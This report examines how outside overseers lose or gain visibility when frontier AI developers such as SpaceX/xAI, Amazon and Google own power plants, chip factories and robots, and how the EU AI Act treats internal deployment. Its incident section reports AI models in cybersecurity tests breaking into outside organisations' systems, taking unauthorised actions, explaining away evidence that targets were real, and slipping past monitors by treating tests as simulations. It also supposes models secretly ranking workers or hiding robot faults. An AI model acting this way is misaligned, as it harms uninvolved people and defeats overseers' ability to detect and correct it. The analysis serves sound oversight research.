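# How outsiders can oversee AI developers that own power plants, factories and robots

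## What does it mean for an AI developer to integrate into physical production, and who is doing it?

Until recently, companies that developed artificial intelligence (AI) were software businesses. They trained models in data centres, often on other companies' computers, and sold access to those models. Several have since moved into physical production, which means generating power, making chips or other goods, or building or running robots and vehicles. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and is planning a chip factory in Texas. Amazon has deployed a million robots in its own warehouses. Google's parent company agreed in December 2025 to buy a firm that develops power plants.

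Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns successive stages of production that separate companies could run and trade between. A bakery that buys a flour mill has integrated vertically, and so has an AI developer that buys the power station next to its computers. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

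Integration matters to outside overseers, who are people or institutions that check a company but aren't under its control, such as regulators, courts, auditors, journalists, researchers and neighbours. They monitor deployment by finding out where AI runs and what it does there, detect misuse, and enforce rules by making the company stop, repair or pay.

All three tasks are easier when companies have to deal with each other. If a developer sells a model to an independent carmaker, the sale is an arm's-length transaction, a deal between independent parties that leaves contracts, invoices and a counterparty who can testify. If the developer runs the same model in its own car factory, that is internal deployment, which means the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public can use the model too. Internal deployment may leave no invoice or counterparty. However,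 a factory is large and in a known place, and the laws on smoke, machinery and building permits are decades older than any law on AI. How much either effect matters depends on how far a company has integrated, which is often less than its announcements suggest.

### From contract to ownership

The loosest tie between a developer and its supplier is a long-term purchase contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with xAI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, as SpaceWar reported from SpaceX's stock-market filing. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, the payments come to $15 billion a year, about four fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

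A minority stake ties the companies a little more closely, since the buyer owns part of the other firm but cannot direct it. Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, invested $2 billion in xAI, and that investment became a stake of less than 1% in SpaceX when SpaceX bought xAI. Google is also a SpaceX shareholder (Albergotti, 2026, *SpaceX, xAI merger signals Big Tech's evolution*).

In a jointly run plant, two companies share a site and its output. They have to agree on who pays and who owns the designs, and each has people who know what the other is doing. When one company owns the whole plant, there is no second company to negotiate with it or know what it is doing. For example, xAI and SpaceX could bill each other as separate companies until they combined in February 2026, and payments between them are now internal accounting entries.

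Tesla and SpaceX fit none of these degrees neatly, because they have the same chief executive, Elon Musk, but different shareholders. Musk controls more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth at Tesla, according to *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published on the day in December 2026 when the two companies gave up merger talks. Deals between them are not fully at arm's length, since Musk has influence on both sides, but they do leave records. SpaceX had to list them in its S-1, the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. According to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mostly large batteries for its data centres. SpaceX bought another $144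 million, up from $4 million the year before.

### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

SpaceX's purchase of xAI is the clearest case of one company owning both a frontier AI developer and heavy industry. Musk had founded xAI only three years earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), and xAI had absorbed the social network X in 2025. The deal closed on 2 February 2026. It valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX described the company it was forming as "vertically-integrated". In June the combined company sold shares to the public.

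Much of this is already operating. SpaceX launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network, makes Starlink kits in a factory at Bastrop, Texas, and trains xAI's Grok models in Memphis, where xAI had also installed its own gas turbines. SpaceWar found $23.85 billion in servers and networking equipment and $14.05 billion in construction in progress on SpaceX's balance sheet, and on that basis called it primarily an AI data centre company by assets. Sales are still small by comparison. The unit that holds X and xAI brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios, which is less than Anthropic's contract is worth in a single month.

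Terafab, the chip factory, is at a much earlier stage. Musk announced it in March 2026 as a plant in Austin that Tesla and SpaceX would run jointly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026). Fortune (2026) described a plan to make one type of chip mainly for Tesla's cars, robotaxis and Optimus humanoid robots, and a high-power type for SpaceX and xAI to use in space. The target is to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of electrical power. Intel, which has built chip factories before, joined in April.

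In May, SpaceX filed its S-1, in which it was legally required to be candid. It told investors that it had only "a general framework" with Tesla, and that the two companies had not settled the financial terms, the intellectual property or the length of the collaboration. Every specific project would need a separate agreement, and neither Tesla nor Intel had any obligation to stay. Electrek concluded that Musk had rushed out the announcement ahead of the share sale. That is a guess about his motive, but the May filing clearly differs from the March speech.

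On 6 August 2026 Texas announced a site for Terafab in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, with a first phase of more than $16.8 billion, 3,000 jobs and a planned 100 million square feet of floor space (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). The governor named SpaceX as the builder and offered it a $30 million grant, but Tesla presented the plant as a shared one (Electrek, *Tesla, SpaceX confirm 'Terafab' chip fab site*, 2026). An overseer would want to know whether Terafab will be a joint plant or a SpaceX plant with Tesla as its customer, and this is still unclear. In October, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still called the facility "proposed".

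Optimus belongs to Tesla, not SpaceX. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using the robot in any material way, and Tesla said it would convert a car line in Fremont, California, to build it. Combining frontier model training with mass production of humanoid robots is therefore still a plan, and it now needs the cooperation of both companies' shareholders. Tesla's solar factory is also still a plan. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that Tesla wants the factory to supply panels for SpaceX's orbital data centres. Those data centres do not exist yet either.

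### Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Prometheus

Amazon started earlier than Musk and is further along. It bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 for $775 million and turned it into an in-house supplier. In July 2025 Amazon said that it had deployed its millionth robot, and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that routes the robots around its warehouses. Most of them are low wheeled units that carry shelves, not humanoids. It is debatable whether Amazon's own models are at the frontier, but the company already builds the robots, owns the warehouses, employs the workers and trains the model that routes the robots. No one else in this group has vertical integration in daily operation on that scale.

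Google has gone furthest on energy. In December 2025 its parent, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, which develops power plants together with data centres, for $4.75 billion in cash, plus debt. In robotics, Google has moved away from ownership. It bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013 and sold it four years later. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, now develops Gemini Robotics, a family of models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements, and works with outside robot makers, including Boston Dynamics. This difference matters considerably for oversight because a robot maker that licenses Google's model has a contract with Google and its own reasons to complain if something goes wrong with the model.

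OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has moved into physical production mostly through contracts. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data centre programme with the investor SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle, and gave a headline figure of $500 billion over four years. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI buys computing from Oracle. OpenAI also designs chips with Broadcom for other companies to manufacture. It closed its robotics team in 2021 and later built a new one. These commitments are large, but they involve suppliers, lenders and landlords, any of which can end up in court with OpenAI or in front of a regulator.

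Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos of Amazon runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj, is the hardest company to classify. In June 2026 it raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion to build what it calls an "artificial general engineer", software that designs physical products such as jet engines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*). According to a profile by 宇航猿 (2026), *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造"物理世界的OpenAI"*, Bezos said in November that the system takes 12 hours to finish certain design jobs, such as for valves or radio equipment, that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. The profile counted about 250 employees and no tools yet open to the public. Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, was testing the system on two projects.

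The evidence so far suggests that Prometheus has more modest plans than some press reports imply. Those reports describe it as buying manufacturers and running them with its own AI, which would quickly make it a fully integrated company. *貝佐斯旗下 Prometheus 募資 120 億美元 AI 瞄準工業工程效率革命* (葉, 2026) reports that most of the new money will go into computing, with further acquisitions under consideration. The purchase it records, of General Agents in 2025, was of another AI start-up. The total raised is unclear. 宇航猿 puts it at about $14.5 billion, while 葉's figures add up to about $18 billion. Bezos has ruled out building humanoid robots. He has also said that governments should regulate AI where people apply it, as the US aviation and drug agencies do, a reasonable position that also suits a company selling design tools.

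### The developers and factories that stay separate

Business coverage in early 2026 could give the impression that every large technology company was about to become an industrial one. Albergotti described Big Tech's move from software into industry and then into space as a "natural evolution" and treated a merger of SpaceX and Tesla as a matter of time, but ten months later the merger talks had failed over price. Albergotti also acknowledged the opposing case that Earth has plenty of energy and ore, and that the technical and financial hurdles to getting either from orbit are enormous.

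Many firms keep AI development and physical production under separate ownership. Anthropic rents its Memphis computing from a competitor. Arda, a start-up, sells AI for running factories to manufacturers that remain independent. PhysicsX, another start-up, competes with Prometheus in engineering software, as do the established design-software companies Autodesk, Synopsys and Cadence, which 葉 lists among those that have built AI into their tools. A parts maker that buys from one of these firms gets much of the same technology without changing owners or giving up its documents.

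Even AI developers that integrate into physical production still buy from other companies. Musk said his companies would buy every chip that Samsung, TSMC and Micron could sell them, according to Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?*. SpaceX told investors that it expected to keep getting "a significant portion of our compute hardware" from other companies, as quoted in Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*.

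### Why own what you could buy?

The standard explanation of why companies exist starts with Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase argued that buying on the market has costs beyond the price, because someone has to find a supplier, negotiate, write the contract and check the delivery. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm takes a job in-house when organising it there costs less than buying it, and stops growing when the next job would be cheaper to buy.

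From the 1970s on, Oliver Williamson worked out that those costs become large mainly when one side has to invest in something that is worth little outside the relationship. Suppose an independent company builds a power plant beside a remote data centre. Once the plant is running, the data centre has no other source of power and the plant has no other customer, so either side can threaten to walk away unless it gets a better price. A contract helps, but it can't cover everything that might happen over twenty years. If both sides foresee this, the power company may never build the plant, or one company may buy the other.

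Williamson's reasoning fits the pattern among AI developers fairly well. A server hall can run anyone's model, so Anthropic can rent one from a rival and leave with 90 days' notice. A production line that makes chips for one company's robots would have almost no other use, so we would expect that company to own it.

Shortages of chips and power also push AI developers to integrate. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," Musk said in March 2026. By his figures, the world's chip industry makes 20 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year, 2% of the terawatt that SpaceX, xAI and Tesla would use. The terawatt is Musk's own forecast, so the size of the shortage depends partly on his companies' plans. But SpaceX also disclosed in its filing that it has no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers, which gives it good reason to worry about supply even if it needs far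 less than a terawatt. Power is the other bottleneck, and a developer that owns power plants does not have to wait for a utility.

Another motive for integration is faster engineering. When different companies design, make and package a chip, they have to negotiate each change. A single organisation that does all three can try the change sooner, which is how Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* explained the project.

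The last reason is specific to AI. Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how to tighten a bolt or notice that a bearing is about to fail. Bezos's analogy is that someone who reads a thousand books on gymnastics is still a bad gymnast. A company that owns factories, vehicles or warehouses can record what happens in them and train on it without asking a customer for permission. It is hard to tell from outside how much of an advantage this gives. The alternative is to make deals with many manufacturers, which yields more varied data but requires many more contracts.

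### Does AI itself make companies larger?

These reasons would apply to any industry with scarce inputs and specialised machines. A more ambitious argument is that AI changes the balance between large and small firms across the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 case against central planning. Hayek argued that no planner can run an economy well, because the planner needs knowledge that people on the spot have and much of it cannot be passed on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens if AI makes it possible to pass that knowledge on.

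In their small model, a headquarters works with two local managers, each of whom runs one asset, such as a café. Each party chooses how much effort to invest, which no contract can specify in advance. They then split the proceeds by a bargaining rule, the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. A manager's incentive is then a weighted sum of the incentives from working with everyone (1/3), with headquarters only (1/6) and alone (1/2).

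Who owns the cafés changes the last two components. If headquarters owns both, it can run them together, and this multiplies the return on a manager's effort in the pairing with headquarters by a factor λ, which is at least 1. The manager alone then has nothing to work with. If each manager owns a café, the multiplier disappears from the pairing, but a manager alone can still earn a fraction α of what the pair would. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, that is, when

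λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more incentive when it owns the assets, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If a manager alone could achieve 20% of the paired result, running the cafés together would have to raise the return on effort by more than 60%.

Now add Hayek. If only the manager on the spot knows how to run each café, owning the second café does nothing for headquarters when it is working with the first manager alone. The multiplier vanishes and local ownership wins. AI reverses this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue, by turning know-how into data that headquarters can own and copy. It also raises the number of assets that headquarters can keep track of. With N assets of which headquarters can handle only K, the condition becomes

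λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 20%, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés and about 1.25 if it can handle all ten. Better AI lowers this threshold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

The underlying ownership theory comes from work on vertical integration, so it is reasonable to apply it to an AI developer buying factories. But the model assumes that managers cannot make deals with each other that leave out headquarters, and independent manufacturers often make such deals. The evidence is also mostly about retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, and the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across US industries, the top four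 firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that spend heavily on information technology have grown faster. This evidence fits the theory, but none of it involves a frontier developer, and a retail chain that takes over its competitors is not integrating vertically.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe factors that would work against centralization. Some knowledge may be hard to record, especially about rare events, for which there is little data. Some decisions cannot wait for a signal to travel to headquarters and back. In turbulent periods, a local manager who can react at once may do better than a plan. Legislators can also intervene through merger control, structural separation (a legal ban on one company operating in two linked stages of production), or a requirement to keep a human in the loop.

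If headquarters' knowledge also becomes possible to copy, an independent plant can buy it and combine it with its own machines, which makes staying independent practical where it wasn't before. The chapter gives this condition only a short paragraph, although it matters most for factories. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central ownership to win wherever assets depend heavily on one another. Arda's business depends on there being enough factories whose assets are less interdependent.

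## What do outsiders stop seeing when developer, supplier and user are one company?

An independent factory that buys AI from a developer keeps its own records of their dealings, and the companies that sell the factory computing, electricity and insurance keep records too. Although none of these companies set out to oversee AI, a regulator, court or journalist can ask them, as well as the developer, where a model runs and what it does there. When one company is the developer, supplier and user, some of these records are never created, and others are held by companies that know much less about the AI.

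### Where outside knowledge comes from

The most direct way to learn about a model is to use it. Once a model is on sale, researchers can open an account and test it, with or without the developer's approval. But a developer that wants a model only for its own plants need not release it. Some laboratories already keep models to themselves. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One was, according to OpenAI (2026), an "internal-only research prototype" never meant for the public, so outside researchers had no chance to test it first. Government testers can fill part of this gap, but only if developers give them the model. According to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute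 (AISI), a government testing body it had never bypassed before.

Customer contracts show who uses a model, what they use it for, and what the developer promised. A customer whose production line stops has money at stake and can complain to the developer, then to a court or a reporter. Inside a single company, the same complaint goes from one department to another under the same boss, and neither department can sue the other.

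A cloud provider knows who is paying for its computers, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It may also check who the customer is before opening an account. Some of this information becomes public. For example, SpaceX disclosed the terms of its contract with Anthropic in a stock-market filing. A developer that runs its models in its own data centre has the same information about itself, but no outside provider does.

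Chip sales are another clue to how much computing a developer has. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) maps the chip supply chain from the makers of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to the laboratories that train models. It examines all 300 possible pairs among 25 companies. Companies at the chip-making end had tended to buy up their suppliers, while AI laboratories and cloud companies mostly had partnerships. Aguirre tentatively lists a desire for secrecy among the reasons for such close ties.

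Aguirre argues that an integrated company can control what outsiders learn about how many AI chips it has and how large its training runs are. Aguirre's example is Google, whose in-house AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), are less well known than the chips Nvidia sells. Aguirre doesn't measure the difference, but the reason seems fairly clear. Nvidia's customers can count the chips they buy, test them and talk about them, while the large technology companies' own chips have typically been available only through their own cloud services, according to the OECD's report *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. A cloud customer such as Anthropic can still run models on TPUs and find out how fast they are, but it can't find out how many Google keeps for itself.

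A developer that designs its own chips usually still has another company manufacture them, and that manufacturer knows how many chips it has delivered and to whom. In 2024, 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, used technology from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If a developer had its own chip factory, as SpaceX wants with Terafab, no outside manufacturer would have that delivery record. The developer would still need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which the OECD describes as supplying every maker of AI accelerators. ASML's sales would give outsiders a rough idea of what the factory could make, but not of what it did make or where the chips went.

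Outsiders can also use a site's request for grid power to estimate how many AI chips the site can run. A large site that wants grid power has to ask the utility for a connection and state how much power it needs, where and by when. Suppose it requests 150 megawatts, and each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site would then have enough power for about 100,000 chips. A developer that generates all its own power doesn't need to make this request, although it may need permission to burn the fuel.

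Before covering a factory, an insurer may send an engineer to inspect the machinery, the fire protection and the record of past accidents. The engineer's report is rarely public, but a court can ask for it. Integration doesn't by itself end these inspections, since the developer can still buy insurance. But a very rich company can afford to carry its own risks, and if it does, no insurer has a reason to visit. It is unclear how closely the engineers examine software.

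The best evidence from other fields is about suppliers' records, because tax offices have relied on them for decades. Under a value-added tax, a manufacturer can subtract the tax it paid on its inputs from the tax it owes on its sales, so it wants an invoice for every purchase. If a supplier leaves the sale out of its tax return, the two companies' records don't match. A company that makes its own inputs has no supplier whose records could contradict it. Aguirre reports that economists consider it fairly well established that vertically integrated firms can dodge tax more easily, but that less research exists on rules requiring companies to disclose other information.

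The comparison with AI is reasonable but limited. Invoice matching works because both sides have to report the sale. A factory that buys an AI model usually doesn't have to report the purchase, so even when the companies are separate, their records may go unread until something goes wrong.

### The same robot plant under two owners

Two hypothetical robot-assembly plants illustrate how these changes add up. Both do the same work, with the same AI model directing the mechanical arms on the line. An independent manufacturer owns the first plant, buys the model as a product, rents computing from a cloud company and takes power from the grid. The second plant belongs to the model's developer, which also owns the data centre and the generators.

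The table is illustrative and does not come from a survey of real plants. It lists the likely records and the parties that an official or court with the right powers could order to produce them. Those powers differ between countries.

| What an overseer wants to know | Independent manufacturer's plant | Developer's own plant |
|---|---|---|
| Which model runs the line, and what it may do | Licence contract: manufacturer, developer | Internal plans: developer |
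| How often the model fails | Complaints and support messages: manufacturer, developer | Internal fault reports: developer |
| How much computing it uses | Bills and usage logs: cloud company, manufacturer | Usage logs: developer |
| How much power the plant uses | Connection request and meter readings: utility, manufacturer | Generator logs and fuel bills: developer, fuel supplier |
| What state the machinery is in | Survey: insurer, manufacturer | Survey, if the developer buys insurance: insurer, developer |
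| What the plant buys | Invoices: parts suppliers, manufacturer | Invoices for whatever the developer doesn't make: parts suppliers, developer |
| Who has been hurt | Accident records and testimony: manufacturer, workers | Accident records and testimony: developer, workers |

Outsiders still see some of what happens at the developer's plant. A fuel supplier knows how much gas it delivered, a parts supplier knows how many motors it sold, and workers know who got hurt. But in the top three rows, which cover the AI itself, the developer is the only company involved.

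Suppose an update to an AI model makes a factory's robot arm swing too far. An independent manufacturer would stop the line, complain to the developer, and perhaps ask for a refund. If the developer denied that the update caused the problem, the manufacturer could use its own logs as evidence. If the developer owns the factory, its engineers may well fix the problem faster because they can examine the model and the arm together. But unless someone is hurt, the company may have no reason to tell anyone outside.

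Officials can sometimes investigate even when they have only one company to ask. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the subpoena came about a month after OpenAI had publicly admitted its part, so the officials knew what to ask about. Demanding the log of an incident is much harder when nobody outside the company has heard of it.

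### When the developer is the user

Selling a model also gives the seller a reason to watch the buyers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Anthropic picks the cases, so no outsider can tell how much misuse it missed. Still, it has little to lose by publishing them, because the culprits are other people and it loses only one customer when it closes an account.

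The incentives are different when the developer is also the user. An engineer might use a model to attack a personal enemy, or a plant manager might use it to identify workers who are organising a union. The company's security team can deal with cases like these, and may do so well, if senior management supports it. But if the chief executive ordered the use, the team would have to act against the person who runs the company. An independent manufacturer that misused a model this way could lose its access, but no vendor can cut off a developer that owns both the model and the computers it runs on.

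The Hugging Face break-in showed how differently the industry can treat users inside and outside a developer, even when each decision about safety filters makes sense separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. The OpenAI models behind the attack, by contrast, had been running without the usual filters because OpenAI wanted to measure everything they could do.

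### How the 2026 test incidents came to light

The break-in was one of several incidents in 2026 in which models taking cybersecurity tests entered the real systems of outside organisations. No one had told the models to attack those organisations, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense. The incidents are good evidence on how outsiders learn about trouble inside a developer, because we can trace who noticed what, and when.

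Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The models got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI's statement fairly credits its own security team with discovering the activity, but Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that discovery.

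OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around the end of May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to, according to Axios, which cites the company's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not looked, these incidents might still be unknown.

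That review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for an upcoming outside review of the other three by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. The search was large, but Anthropic was using its own AI to check its own AI's conduct. Anthropic also found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the test as only a simulation.

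The public learned about the incidents at Meta and Google from reporters. The technology news site The Information revealed that a Meta model had broken into another company, and Meta confirmed it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to 5 August, but Osmonbekov dates the first report to 6 August. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the developers had taken to detect the behaviour and that they had not been watching their models in real time.

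In May, a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular said that it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Outsiders know that about seven weeks passed between that warning and Google's public confirmation because the tester was a separate company that gave its own account. If Google had run the test alone, they would have had no outside tester to ask.

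Two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and announced a new process for reporting such problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

AISI, the UK testing body, found a separate incident in its own tests in July, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against people uninvolved in the test. AISI (2026) has published an incident report and a study of why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. This time the testers were outside the developer and published their findings without waiting for the press to find out.

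Developers disclosed a good deal themselves, and Anthropic's searches went further than any outsider's could have. But the known self-disclosures all came after Hugging Face had raised the alarm, and they depended on what the companies chose to search for. The earliest of these incidents happened in January, six months before any became public.

A developer-run factory might be harder to monitor than these tests were. At Hugging Face and in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, a model reached someone else's computer, so an outsider had at least a chance of noticing. A model that secretly ranks workers for dismissal, or hides faults in the developer's own robots, may never access another company's systems. Employees are the most likely to notice, but they also have the most to lose by speaking up.

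Outside reviewers can make up for some of this if the developer lets them in. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. OpenAI also brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research. Such access matters because a company's first account of an incident can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the models' disposition to act as intended). By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. To its credit, Anthropic corrected itself, but without outside access the public would have to trust every company to do the same.

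### What a single owner makes easier

There is also a serious argument that integration helps oversight, partly because a single owner has no partner to blame. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the AI laboratories did not fully agree on test procedures and safeguards (Sabin). Anthropic traced its models' internet access to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. When a robot made by one company injures someone while running another company's model in a third company's factory, a court may spend years deciding who was responsible. If the robot, model and factory all belong to one company, the injured person knows whom to sue.

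A single owner won't necessarily make fewer mistakes. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's own and ran on OpenAI's network, yet nobody stopped it after the early warnings. Large companies have internal boundaries too. Disputes between companies make it slower to establish who is to blame, but they are also one way outsiders find out what happened. When one company owns everything, it is easier to hold someone responsible for a known accident, but accidents can be harder for outsiders to discover.

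A single owner can also adopt a safety standard everywhere at once. Aguirre suggests that integrated companies could quickly build monitoring and shutdown mechanisms into AI chips, and could more easily follow strict rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Anthropic, for example, is previewing a Model Hardware Standard, a specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. It has to persuade each of them to use the standard, whereas a developer that owned the factories could order every plant to comply.

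This is an advantage, particularly for a regulator who would otherwise deal with hundreds of small firms. But the same owner could abandon the standard everywhere just as quickly, and a flaw in the standard would affect every plant. An independent manufacturer with the standard written into its contract could object to the flaw or to the standard being dropped. Aguirre also warns that concentration makes it easier for companies to collude and to gain influence over the officials who regulate them.

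Finally, physical production is hard to hide. A developer can move a model to another data centre without outsiders noticing, but it can't move a chip factory on the scale planned for Terafab. Satellites can photograph the buildings, thermal cameras can show whether a gas turbine is running, and inspectors know where to go. Building at this scale also requires money from investors, who want information.

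This is a large increase in exposure for a company that used to make only software. But outsiders mostly gain knowledge of the site, such as its size, how much fuel it burns and whether it is operating, and mostly lose knowledge of the AI. A satellite image of the robot plant would look the same whoever owned it, and would not show which model was directing the arms or what had changed in the last update. An independent manufacturer could have answered those questions. When the developer owns the plant, an inspector has to get the answers from the developer or its workers, and needs the legal power to demand them.

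## Do AI safety laws cover a model used only in its developer's own plants?

Regulators can demand answers about a model only if a law applies to it, and product laws usually apply once a company sells something. A toy maker has to meet safety standards before its toys reach the shops, but not while it tests a prototype in its workshop. An AI law that worked the same way would not cover a model that its developer used only in its own plants.

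*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to assumptions that AI law inherited from product law. Lawmakers assumed that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger comes from outside users, and that legal duties should begin when the product enters the market. The European Union, California and New York have all partly moved beyond those assumptions. California's and New York's laws explicitly mention internal use. In the EU, whether the law covers internal use depends on a few definitions.

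### The EU AI Act's definitions

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with whatever else it needs to do a job, which in a factory means cameras, software and motor controls. The Act applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there. For general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, the article on scope lists only placing them on the market.

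"Placing on the market" means supplying something for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that connects its model to its own robots in Germany seems to be putting a system into service, so there is a fairly strong case that the law covers it.

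Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, adds three ways the Act could cover such a model. First, the Act applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, which includes a developer using its model in its own German plant. Second, it applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output, so a developer that sent instructions from servers in Texas to robot arms in Germany would probably still be covered. Third, use inside a company's own business could count as "placing on the market", since EU guidance interprets commercial activity broadly. Pistillo admits that this third reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and would erase most of the difference between the two triggers.

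It is harder to show that the Act covers the model than that it covers the system. A developer could argue that the rules for general-purpose models never reach a model it doesn't sell, because the Act does not mention putting a model into service. Pistillo's best answer is recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Under this recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market too. A model can't move a robot until someone connects it to cameras and motors, so nearly every model used in a plant would qualify. Pistillo also points out that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weaker, specialised systems inside a company but leave out its most capable models.

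This argument's weakness is that a recital can help explain an article but can't override it. Pistillo relies on that rule to reject a broad exemption for researchers that recital 109 appears to offer, and a developer's lawyers could use the same rule against recital 97. Kwon and Casper also think most internal models are covered, but they cite an earlier version of Pistillo's work, so the two papers amount to one legal opinion. Pistillo calls the question open, which seems right, although the arguments for coverage are better than those against it.

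### Factories as internal processes, or as laboratories

Recital 97 also contains an exception that matters a great deal for factories, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. The model rules do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights.

A plant that builds robots for sale fails the first condition, because without the model there would be no robots to sell. The case is less clear for a plant that makes chips only for its owner's data centres. The developer could argue that this use is purely internal, and a regulator could reply that the data centres are used to sell AI services to the public. Even if the developer won that argument, it would have to show that the model doesn't affect the rights of workers who work alongside the robots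 or appear on their cameras. An almost unstaffed plant that supplies only the developer's research computers is probably the best candidate for the exception.

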